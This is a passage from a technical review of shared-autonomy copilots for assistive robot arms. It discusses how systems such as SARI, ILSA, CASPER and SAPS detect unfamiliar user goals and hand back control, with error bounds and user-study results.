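The discriminator's inputs and training data limit what it can detect. In the experiments, it received only the latest state and command, although the encoder received the whole history. A single command that matches an old one can therefore make the robot start helping again, even if the previous ten seconds looked nothing like the old task. The distorted paths used in training also stay fairly close to the originals. The discriminator never trains on completely different behavior, so its output there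 depends on how the network extrapolates.

### How far the robot may stop from a new goal

A false match could take the user to the wrong place. Jonnavittula and colleagues bound the resulting error, starting with a robot that moves along a line. All its past recordings lead to an old goal g, and the user now wants a new goal g*. The user's commands are proportional to the remaining distance, plus random noise.

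If β stayed fixed, the robot would stop between the two goals, where the user's pull toward the new goal g* balanced the robot's pull toward g. At β = 0.6, with the goals 20 cm apart, it would stop 12 cm from g*.

The actual bounds depend on the average weight, E[β], and on the highest weight the designer allows, β_max. When E[β] is at least β_max, the expected final error is at most

β_max · |g* − g|

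When E[β] is lower, the limit is

E[β] · σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_H²) · |g* − g|

Here σ_D is the noise in the user's past commands and σ_H is the noise in the current ones. The average weight is

E[β] = exp(−(g* − g)² / (2(σ_D² + σ_H²))) / √(2π(σ_D² + σ_H²))

It falls quickly as the new goal gets farther from the old one. The table sets both noise levels to 0.1 m and the maximum weight to 1.

| Distance between the goals | E[β] before applying the maximum | Largest expected miss |
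|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 2.20 | 0.1 m |
| 0.2 m | 1.04 | 0.2 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.30 | 0.045 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.005 | 0.001 m |

When a new goal is 0.2 m from a familiar one, the robot may go all the way to the familiar goal and stay there. At 0.5 m, the user's commands differ so much from those for the familiar goal that the robot hands back almost all control. The worst case is a new goal close enough to a familiar one for the robot to confuse them but far enough away for the confusion to matter. Someone who usually reaches for a cup would have more trouble reaching for a glass beside it than for a cupboard across the room.

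*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) independently supports this. It describes an automated search for situations in which the method of Javdani and colleagues fails. The method failed when two goals were close together and the user's commands were noisy, or when one goal was in front of the other. Nearby goals can evidently cause failures even when both are on the robot's list of possible goals.

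Noisier past commands make a wider range of commands look familiar, so if σ_D doubles to 0.2 m, the possible miss for a goal 0.3 m away rises from 0.045 m to 0.17 m. Noise in the current commands can have the opposite effect. If σ_H triples to 0.3 m, the possible miss falls to 0.024 m. A better explanation for this than the published one is that the robot takes control mainly when a noisy command happens to resemble an old one, and replacing such a command changes little. Jonnavittula and colleagues explain that noisy commands are easier to distinguish from past ones, but in this example the average weight rises from 0.30 to 0.80.

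These bounds rest on strong assumptions. The robot has seen only one goal and imitates the past commands perfectly. The user doesn't push harder when the robot resists, though a real person probably would.

The least realistic assumption is that β equals the probability density of the user's command under past behavior. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, as the table shows, and its value depends on the units of measurement. Repeating the calculation in centimeters, with goals 20 cm apart and noise of 10 cm, gives an average weight of about 0.01 and a largest miss of 1 mm, compared with 20 cm when the calculation is in meters. A real discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, and changing the units on paper would not affect the robot. The figures in the table are not predictions for any particular machine, but the pattern is the same in both units: the limit is small for very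 close and very distant goals and largest in between.

Jonnavittula and colleagues compared the bounds with trained versions of SARI. In one dimension, they trained it on 250 demonstrations by a simulated user and ran 10,000 trials for each new goal. The errors closely matched the second bound and stayed below the first. They found the same pattern when a simulated user controlled a real arm in three dimensions, with 25 demonstrations and five trials per goal. The bounds are therefore a reasonable guide for a simulated user who follows the assumptions.

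Lowering β_max reduces the worst-case miss but leaves the user with more of the work on familiar tasks. With a maximum of 0.6, the possible miss for a goal 20 cm away falls from 20 cm to 12 cm.

### SARI with simulated users

Jonnavittula and colleagues then tested a familiar task and a new one on a real arm with a simulated user. SARI had five examples of the user opening a drawer but none of the user reaching for a cup. The researchers added increasing random noise to the commands and measured effort, the time the user spent giving commands relative to the average time for the task.

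On the familiar drawer task, SARI reduced the user's effort at every noise level. On the new cup task, effort was no higher than with manual control and often lower, because reaching for the cup began much like reaching for the drawer. The robot could automate that part of the motion and then hand back control.

This suggests that SARI can avoid interfering with a new task while still helping a user whose inputs are noisy on a familiar one. But effort doesn't directly measure how hard the robot pulled the wrong way or where the hand ended up. The similar start was also an advantage here. If the cup had been right next to the drawer handle, the similarity could have lasted long enough for SARI to take the user to the wrong place.

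SARI's separate discriminator proved useful in another test, in which the user lifted a glass. The alternative method ran a policy network several times with random parts switched off and returned control to the user whenever its outputs differed. After five demonstrations, this method treated minor variations as unfamiliar and rarely helped, while SARI's confidence stayed high throughout.

SARI also has to distinguish between familiar tasks as their number grows. Its final error stayed roughly constant as the number of goals rose to 20. With more complex skills, such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl, performance declined as the number of skills rose to eight. Different skills pass through similar states, where the robot can't easily identify the skill the user intends.

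### SARI with people

In the first user study, which Jonnavittula and Losey had already reported, 10 people controlled a seven-joint arm. They reached for two familiar objects, then performed two new tasks nine times each, with SARI retraining after every three attempts.

In the second study, 10 other people used a six-joint arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour in soup and stir. Each person poured with a robot trained only on dropping, and stirred with a robot trained on dropping and pouring. They also did each task with a robot trained on that task. The researchers set β_max to 0.6 and compared SARI with manual control and with their own implementation of situational confidence.

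The third was a pilot study with one person with a disability who regularly uses assistive arms. The participant controlled the arm remotely for an hour while watching a video feed.

| Study | Known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Reaching for a notepad and a tape measure: less effort than manual control, no significant difference from list-based blending | Reaching for a cup and opening a drawer: manual at first, with significantly less effort on the drawer after six repetitions |
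| Second, 10 people | Dropping, pouring and stirring: less time at the controls than with either alternative, and less opposition than with situational confidence | Pouring and stirring: much lower average β than with situational confidence, which significantly slowed people down |
| Pilot, one person | Dropping and pouring: higher average β and less opposition than with situational confidence | None |

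The 10 participants in the second study also noticed the difference. They rated manual control best at giving back control, as one would expect, but rated SARI significantly higher than situational confidence. Nine of the 10 preferred SARI overall.

The first study doesn't compare SARI with list-based blending on a new task. Jonnavittula and colleagues illustrate the danger of a fixed list with a user who wanted to open the drawer when the robot's list contained only the notepad and tape. The robot pulled toward the notepad, the user pulled toward the drawer, and the arm got stuck. SARI opened the drawer smoothly there, but it had already trained on six repetitions of that task. The example shows the value of learning a task, but not how SARI would have behaved on the first attempt.

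The second study is the real test of handing back control, and it is fairly demanding because all three tasks take the hand to the same pan. SARI's low average β is good evidence that it recognized the new tasks as unfamiliar. Jonnavittula and colleagues also measured how often the robot's motion opposed the user's, the most direct sign of interference, but reported it only for known tasks.

Situational confidence did surprisingly badly on the new tasks. β stayed close to its maximum of 0.6, whereas it had fallen to zero in Zurek and colleagues' own experiment with unlisted tasks. The listed goals in that experiment were two separate locations, but in the later study the robot had to learn a cost function for each complete skill, which took more than eight hours per model. If the learned costs were too small, even a badly fitting path would have produced high confidence. The shared pan may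 also have made pouring look like an acceptable way of dropping a lemon. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using situational confidence with learned skills, and doesn't contradict the earlier success with simple goals.

### Predicting a range of motions

Zhao and colleagues developed a check for latent-action decoders, which normally output one motion with no indication of how reliable it is. In their method, conformalized teleoperation, the decoder also predicts an upper and lower limit for each joint's velocity. This interval is meant to contain the user's intended motion 90% of the time.

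The decoder first learns the limits from demonstrations. The system then calibrates them to a particular user by comparing each interval with the motion that user actually intended, and stretching the intervals by whatever factor is necessary. It also adjusts the allowed miss rate, m, after every step:

m_new = m + 0.005 · (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the intended motion fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers m by 0.0045, which makes the next intervals wider. A hit raises m by 0.0005, which makes them narrower. One miss cancels out nine hits, so the process settles at a miss rate of 10%.

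Finally, the system flags any command whose interval is wider than a threshold. The robot could then stop, ask what the user wants or collect more data, but Zhao and colleagues did not test these responses.

The method guarantees 90% coverage only in the long run. After T steps, the miss rate is guaranteed to be within 0.905 / (0.005 · T) of the 10% target. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target takes 3,620 steps, but one test recording had only 35. For a task that short, evidence that the method meets its target has to come from experiments.

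| Test user | Coverage without calibration | Coverage with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar way of grasping a cup | 52.7% | 92.6% |
| "Alice," direct paths to two goals | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| "Bob," very indirect paths to the same goals | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| Familiar joystick habits | 68% | Higher, but below 90% |
| Four sets of unfamiliar joystick habits | Under 10% | Higher, but below 90% |

Without calibration, the decoder was badly overconfident with out-of-distribution users. With calibration, the system flagged only the start of Alice's movement, when either goal was still possible. For Bob, it flagged commands throughout the path, although the decoder predicted some stretches well. The four users with unfamiliar joystick habits were a program and three people new to this kind of control. For the person whose habits differed most from the training data, the system flagged every command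 after the first.

None of these users had a goal absent from training. A researcher played both Alice and Bob, and Bob took unusual routes to familiar goals. The people with unfamiliar joystick habits watched a recorded motion toward a familiar goal and marked how they would have moved the joystick. These are good tests of unfamiliar behavior, but they don't show how soon the system would flag a user who had a new goal.

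The flag also doesn't show why an interval is wide. In one set of demonstrations, half the recordings showed the cup gripped by its lip and half by its handle. In another, a single person always used the handle but moved imprecisely on the way to it. The intervals widened in both cases, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish differing preferences from imprecise training data. The distinction matters because the robot should ask if the user might want another grasp, but can usually carry on if the demonstrators were merely careless in open space.

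The opposite problem, an interval that is too narrow, may be more serious for a new goal. The interval starts out narrow where the demonstrators all moved precisely and in the same way. A user who wants something else there gets the usual motion without warning, and the interval widens only after the system has registered some misses.

Detecting a miss requires information about the motion the user intended. In the experiments, the researchers had this information because they calibrated on complete recordings of the desired motion. In everyday use, the robot receives only the joystick command, and it needs a decoder because that command doesn't specify the motion of all seven joints. The user or a caregiver would have to demonstrate some motions first, and demonstrations of familiar goals would not produce the misses that reveal a new goal.

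*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) reduces this burden by using occasional corrections. In its experiment, a robot wiped a whiteboard while a person intervened through a virtual-reality controller. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty rose above the threshold and it asked for help. The natural imprecision of the person's straight strokes did not raise it that far. Corrections can help a robot distinguish a change of plan from ordinary noise, at least when the change is as obvious as a zigzag.

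### Clumsy control or a new goal

Without such corrections, a clumsy user with a familiar goal can look like a skilled user with a new one. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen when a user is extremely noisy. This is a serious objection to handing back control, because clumsy users need help the most.

Suppose the robot has learned to reach only a cup straight ahead, and the user pushes the joystick 30° to the left. The user may want a sugar bowl in that direction, or may want the cup and have pushed the wrong way. SARI's discriminator, as tested, can't distinguish these cases because it receives only the latest command and state.

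A longer record of commands helps if the user's errors are random. If each command is typically off by 30° and the errors are independent, the average of 25 commands is typically off by only 6°, so a steady 30° lean to the left is strong evidence of a new goal. Goals close to a familiar one are again the hardest to recognize. If the sugar bowl is only 5° to the left of the cup, the robot needs 144 commands to reduce the typical error of the average to 2.5°, half the difference between the two goals.

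Situational confidence uses the whole path but only partly distinguishes a user who wobbles from side to side on the way to the cup from one who heads steadily for the sugar bowl. When the cost is distance from the goal and the hand moves at full speed, each step adds an excess cost of about d · (1 − cos θ), where d is the distance to the goal and θ is the angle between the hand's motion and the direction of the goal. The excess is the same for 30° left and 30° right, so the robot's confidence at first falls as quickly for the first user as for the second. The difference shows only later, as the second user's angle to the cup grows.

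Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as a hand that always drifts left. A robot could learn this habit during familiar tasks and correct for it before judging whether a goal is new. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) is a step toward this because it models the user's intended action separately from the one the interface measured. If the user always drifts 30° to the left, a command 30° to the left probably means the cup, and one 60° to the left probably means the sugar bowl.

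SARI's good results with noisy simulated users only partly answer the objection. Jonnavittula and colleagues added small random errors to copies of the recordings before training, so the networks were trained to tolerate that kind of noise. The simulated users' errors were also random. A user who drifts steadily or reacts slowly produces a smoothly altered path, which may look more like the distorted recordings that the discriminator learned to reject.

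Even a fairly accurate detector would often withdraw help from people who need it, because most everyday tasks are familiar. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are new, and the detector flags 90% of them as new but also flags 10% of the familiar ones. It hands back control in 45 new tasks and 95 familiar ones, so about two thirds of the withdrawals are mistakes. Such a mistake mainly delays someone using a slow robot arm, but it could cause a crash in a spacecraft or drone that the user can barely fly alone.

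Making the copilot slower to withdraw can also hinder the user when the goal changes. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a monkey that steered a robot through a brain implant. In one experiment, the target jumped to another possible location partway through the movement. The monkey reached the new target in 67.4% of trials with assistance and 79.7% without it. The assistance got in the way even though the new target was one of the robot's potential goals.

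The copilot can also give partial help. Fu and colleagues give their assistant a weight of only 0.1, and only when it assigns a goal a probability above 0.8. It withdraws when the user's commands point more than 90° away from the motion that each candidate goal requires. This test is lenient because a user heading 80° away from the nearest match still counts as pursuing a familiar goal. But in that case, if the user and the assistant command equal speeds, the assistant bends the hand's path by only about 6°. At a weight of 0.6, the maximum in SARI's second study, it would bend the path by about 50°. The low weight protects users with new goals, but it also leaves a clumsy user with a familiar goal to do most of the steering.

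The published tests don't show what the best compromise is for people with impaired control. SARI's one participant with a disability attempted only familiar tasks, and the other participants in the SARI and situational-confidence studies came from university communities. In a direct test, people with motor impairments would reach for a familiar object and for a new one placed beside it. Researchers could then count how often the robot stops helping someone reach for the familiar object and how often it pulls someone away from the new one.

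## Whether broader or continued training removes the problem

If a copilot hands back control when the user has a new goal, the user has to do all the work. Researchers hope to offer more help, either by having the copilot learn the new goal from a few uses or by starting with a model trained on such broad data that few goals are unfamiliar. Both approaches require the copilot to recognize the goal and produce motions that achieve it, and a system can recognize a goal without being able to produce those motions.

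### Learning after every use

SARI, which retrains between uses, needs several recordings of a new task before it helps. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ILSA, a copilot designed to improve after every use. ILSA first trains a network on 50 simulated motions per task, in which the robot's hand moves in straight lines from one required position to the next. The network learns to convert the user's joystick command and the positions of the arm and objects into a motion of the hand.

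The simulated motions include no obstacles. In one of the real tasks, the user takes a cup of cereal from under a shelf and pours it into a bowl on top. The copilot has learned to go straight up, so it drives the arm into the shelf. At every step, ILSA compares the direction of the user's command with that of the copilot's motion. If they are less than 60° apart, the robot executes the copilot's motion. Otherwise it pauses briefly, and if the user keeps giving the same command, it executes that command. The user can therefore override the copilot by persisting, which does not work with a diffusion corrector.

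After each use, ILSA makes 10 training passes over the old and new data. Its network outputs an intermediate motion based on the scene alone and a final motion that also depends on the user's command. Two measures limit forgetting. First, the simulated motions train only the intermediate output, while new recordings train both. This keeps the old knowledge in the network without letting it outweigh the single new recording in the final output. Second, the update changes only the part of the network that processes the scene. In a comparison on the cereal task, versions that dropped the old data or updated the whole network did poorly on layouts unlike the ones they had trained on.

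Ten novices used both ILSA and direct control, and ten others used both direct control and a version of the copilot that never updated. Between the first and fourth trials, the average time with ILSA fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds for the cereal task and from 82.0 to 52.7 seconds for putting a pill bottle in a drawer. By the fourth trial, ILSA was significantly faster than the fixed copilot on both tasks, so practice alone does not explain the gain. Averaged over all four trials, ILSA was 13% faster than direct control on the cereal task and 51% faster on the pill bottle task.

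This is good evidence that a copilot can adapt within a few uses, but pretraining had already covered the goal of getting the cereal into the bowl, and only the obstacle was new. Tao and colleagues make the same distinction, describing SARI and situational confidence as ways to add tasks and ILSA as a way to adapt within one. Someone who wanted to put the cereal in a cupboard could do it by persisting with their own commands. ILSA would probably need changes before it could learn to help with that, because its inputs are the positions of the objects that matter to the known task.

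### Recordings made under assistance

A recording made while the copilot was helping contains the copilot's motions as well as the user's. A copilot trained on that recording may learn its own mistakes as if the user had intended them.

Suppose a copilot pulls the hand toward a familiar spot, but the user wants to reach a point 20 cm to its right. If the copilot's arbitration weight is 0.4, the hand stops 12 cm to the right, where the two pulls balance. If the copilot then retrains on that recording alone, it pulls toward 12 cm. With retraining after each attempt, the second ends at 16.8 cm and the third at 18.7 cm. The bias fades only because the user keeps aiming for 20 cm. If the copilot treats the motion as familiar after one use and raises its weight to 0.8, the second attempt ends at 13.6 cm and the third at 14.9 cm. If the user gives up and accepts 12 cm, the recordings contain no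 sign of the error.

ILSA has an explicit safeguard for when the user overrides the copilot. It replaces everything from the start of the copilot's preceding stretch of motion to the end of the user's correction with a straight line. In the cereal task, this removes both the collision with the shelf and the user's downward movement to recover from it. Without the safeguard, completion times fell less in the second and third trials and varied more.

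The safeguard has two gaps. It applies only where the user overrode the copilot, so deviations of less than 60° stay in the recording. At just under 60°, the hand moves in the direction the user wants at only about half its speed, and the system still records the copilot's motion as correct. The straight line is also correct only if the user wanted no detour. If the correction took the hand around a laptop, the straight line may go through the laptop.

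SARI reduces the problem by learning from the user's commands instead of the executed motion, but the copilot still influences where the robot is when the user gives each command.

### A few examples, but for new users

*Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "few-shot" learning to mean adapting to people who control the robot in different ways. The term usually means learning a new task from a handful of examples. The user wears a headset, holds two controllers and demonstrates the beginning of a task, and the robot then finishes it alone.

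The system builds on a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The researchers add a new network that interprets the user's demonstration. In the pretrained parts, they train only small add-on matrices (low-rank adaptation), which should limit forgetting, though the paper doesn't measure this. They add random noise to expert demonstrations to imitate less skilled users. They also reduce each path to a few key points and sometimes cut off the end so that the network learns to work from an incomplete demonstration.

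Eleven people tried Adaptor on six two-armed tasks, such as uncapping a pen and folding a shirt. After 30 minutes of practice, they succeeded 83.2% of the time with Adaptor and 38.4% with direct control. After two hours, the figures were 94.5% and 82.5%. Adaptor helps beginners with tasks it was trained on, but the paper reports neither a test on a task left out of training nor the number of demonstrations each task needed.

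The training data comes from experts using direct control, so it is not biased by assistance. However, the added noise trains the network to treat slightly different paths as having the same intent, so it may mistake a careful movement toward a new goal for a clumsy movement toward a familiar goal beside it. Success in two simulated tasks was highest at a moderate noise level, because too much noise obscured the intent even for trained goals.

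A wrong interpretation is also hard to stop because the user can't intervene while the robot finishes the task. Adaptor scored best on nine of ten questionnaire items, and the exception was perceived safety. If the model can't carry out a user's goal, the user has to return to direct control.

### Asking a vision-language model for the goal

The second hope depends on models trained on internet-scale data. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to guess what the user is doing. While the user drives a two-armed wheeled robot, the model lists the plausible next actions in one query, each pairing a skill with an object, such as pouring into a pan. In each of several parallel queries, it then picks one action from the list, using recent images with the hand's path marked on them. If enough of the picks agree, the robot announces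 the guess aloud, and the user presses one key to accept it or another to refuse. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the action alone.

Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER for three tasks in a public building, such as choosing a jar of pasta from a shelf and pouring it into a container. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% under direct control. Two older methods that picked the target from the hand's movements reached 40.3% and 45.0%.

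The researchers did no task-specific training, so these results support the claim that broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar objects. However, the robot is limited to CASPER's eight ready-made skills: picking up, placing, pouring, pressing a button, tapping a key card, pushing a door and two kinds of navigation. The vision-language model might easily recognize that someone wants to wipe a table, but none of these skills can do it. The researchers also say that CASPER doesn't support finer intentions, such as following a precise path.

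Even when CASPER correctly guesses what the user wants, the skill it runs can fail. One participant complained that such a failure "led to a state where it was harder to control the robot." CASPER uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably guess faster and more accurately, but it would not add to CASPER's eight skills.

Agreement between the queries is also a poor test for a missing goal, because their instructions limit every answer to the same list. Suppose the user wants to store pasta in an empty sweetener box, but the list contains only a pan and a bowl. Every query may return the pan. The researchers present pouring into a sweetener box as a typical error of the older methods that common sense corrects. It is an error for most users, but for this one common sense causes the mistake, much as common demonstrations do for a diffusion corrector.

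The confirmation step protects the user from confident wrong guesses. Such a guess interrupts the user, but the robot moves toward the wrong goal only if the user accepts it. A user who refuses can continue by hand to any goal that direct control allows.

Fu and colleagues, whose *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* compared assistants in three tabletop scenes, let a language model propose new goals throughout the interaction. The system asks for many proposals and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when the estimated coverage,

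C = 1 − f₁ / n

reaches 0.95, where n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of goals that came up only once. It then drops the goals that came up only once. With 20 proposals and one such goal, C is exactly 0.95, so the process stops and discards that goal. This keeps the list short, but the discarded goals are the unusual ones. If the user's commands fit none of the remaining goals, the user keeps full control, and the next request for proposals includes that fact. An unusual goal therefore has a second chance, which it never gets from a fixed list.

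*TASC* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses a vision-language model to narrow down the goals, by listing which objects in view could act on which others. With 10 objects on a table, the model discarded 88.9% of the 90 ordered pairs and kept the ones that the test tasks needed. TASC then helps only with turning the hand. The user controls the hand's position, partly so that the robot's help doesn't distort the movements from which it infers the goal. The user can therefore still move the hand to a discarded goal, though the hand may turn to an unsuitable angle and the user may have to correct it.

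Ten novices inserting a tube into a mug succeeded 90% of the time with TASC and 60% with direct control. The researchers used only correctly inferred object relations, so the study measures how well TASC carries out a goal it has already identified as possible.

### Adding the user's commands to a pretrained policy

Instead of choosing from a library of skills, a copilot can use a pretrained vision-language-action model to produce the motions directly, as *SAPS* does with π0.5. Whenever the user lets go of the joystick, the model has full control. The researchers compared three rules for when the user pushes:

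- **Takeover:** the user has full control of the hand's motion.
- **Blending:** the user and the model each have half.
- **Cosine:** the model's share is 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

The cosine rule gives the user control when the user's and model's commands clearly disagree. The model's share is 0.2% if the user pushes straight back, and half if the commands are 90° apart. But at 60° the model's share is 95%, and if both commands have the same speed, the user bends the hand's path by only about 2°. A user whose new goal lies roughly where the model is heading therefore has very little control unless they exaggerate their commands. The researchers acknowledge that the rule handles partial disagreement poorly and that this could take the hand into an obstacle.

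Fourteen people tried two simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar tasks, and thirteen of them also tried two tasks on a real arm. The table gives success rates.

| Control | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| User alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% |

Blending was no better than direct control in simulation, probably because one task required users to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model's commands, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. This happens when the model is confident but wrong and the user's input can't override it. Takeover and cosine both let the user get out of this deadlock.

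A larger set of LIBERO-PRO tasks comes closer to testing held-out goals. An expert user attempted 10 tasks in which the researchers had either changed the instruction, and with it the goal, or swapped the positions of objects. The model alone succeeded in 15.0% of trials and failed every trial on three of the tasks. With the expert's help, it succeeded in 92.6% to 97.4% of trials, depending on the rule. Direct control reached 98.8%, but successful trials took 46 seconds on average, compared with 11 to 13 seconds with assistance.

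So a model that can't complete a changed task can still save the user a lot of time, presumably because much of the motion is familiar. The result covers only new combinations of trained actions. It also combines changed goals with changed positions, and the success rates don't show how often the arm went to the original goal.

These tests also give reason to doubt that broad pretraining leaves few situations unfamiliar. π0.5 completed 91.3% of subtasks by itself in CALVIN, a simulated kitchen benchmark. But in another simulated task, its success rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers moved the object 15 cm or more from its usual position. A user's corrections raised the rate to about 94%.

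Takeover lets a user push the hand toward an untrained goal, but the model resumes control as soon as the user stops pushing, so pausing to think can undo progress. The gripper is controlled separately. On the real arm, the user's choice to open or close it holds for only five seconds, after which the model can change it. The model could therefore release a cup while the user is carrying it to a place absent from training.

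A man with quadriplegia who was highly experienced with robot arms also tested the system at home. Assistance reduced his task times by 16.9% in simulation and 15.5% on the real arm. He still ranked direct control first in both settings, and he reported a lower workload with it on the real arm.

### When the model shapes the correction

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pretrained model but lets it influence the motion even while the user is correcting it. The model starts each task when the user states it aloud. A camera-based detector estimates when the hand is about to interact with an object. If the model also plans to open or close the gripper at that point, the system suspends that action and asks the user to take part. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

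During a correction, the system treats the joystick command u as uncertain evidence about the right action a:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) · p(a)

Here p(a) is the pretrained model's distribution of actions, and p(u | a) describes how closely the command should match the intended action. In the earlier two-cluster example, the right-hand cluster was centered on 1 with a spread of 0.1. If the user's command is 0.3 and the system assigns it the same spread, the most likely action in that cluster is 0.65, just as with the diffusion corrector at light noise. If the system treats the command as more precise, with a spread of 0.02, the most likely action is 0.33. A designer can therefore give the user more authority, but some pull toward the model's usual actions remains.

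Song and colleagues asked 17 novices to rearrange a table to match a photograph by opening a drawer and putting four objects in their places. The researchers did no further training for these tasks.

| Measure | Direct joystick | Assistron | Model with spoken commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 96.3% | 91.3% | 13.7% |
| Average time | 305.9 s | 324.5 s | Always reached the seven-minute limit |

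People completed slightly less with Assistron than with the joystick alone and took slightly longer. But they gave joystick or voice commands only 56.5% of the time and reported significantly less mental and physical work. They trusted Assistron significantly less than the joystick.

In one episode, the model recognized an instruction but needed help to carry it out. After the drawer was open, a user asked the model to put the grape in it, but the hand stayed at the drawer. The user had to pull it away before the model went for the grape. In another case, the model lost sight of the cup and tried to drop a pen too early. The gripper check, which has no equivalent in SAPS, stopped it, and the user guided the pen to the cup.

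The design suits small corrections like these, but not a goal that the pretrained model can't pursue at all. The researchers acknowledge that local corrections can't reliably fix a serious misunderstanding, and that the method assumes the user's corrections fall within the model's range of actions. They suggest detecting commands outside that range and switching to direct control, but the tested system does not do this.

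### Teaching a missing skill

Fu and colleagues combine both approaches. A broadly trained language model proposes the goals, and the system learns missing skills from the user. In the scene where the assistants had no prepared skills, the user first did each task by hand. The system recorded the path, reduced it to a few waypoints, and had the language model write a short program for the skill. On later uses, it ran the program with new object positions and revised it based on the user's corrections. The assistant's weight of 0.1 also keeps its influence on the recordings small, although nothing removes that influence afterward.

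By the third use, all 12 participants' attempts succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS, and the users spent less time at the joystick. This is the clearest recent example of a system becoming useful on an unfamiliar task. CASPER could still guess at goals in this scene, but it couldn't add the missing skills, and its guesses slowed people down.

The system's only gain over direct control was less joystick time, while success and total time were about the same. Participants repeated these tasks three times only with the new system, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Tao and colleagues did control for practice, using a second group that worked with a fixed copilot for the same number of trials. The user still did the whole task by hand the first time, when the goal was new to the system.
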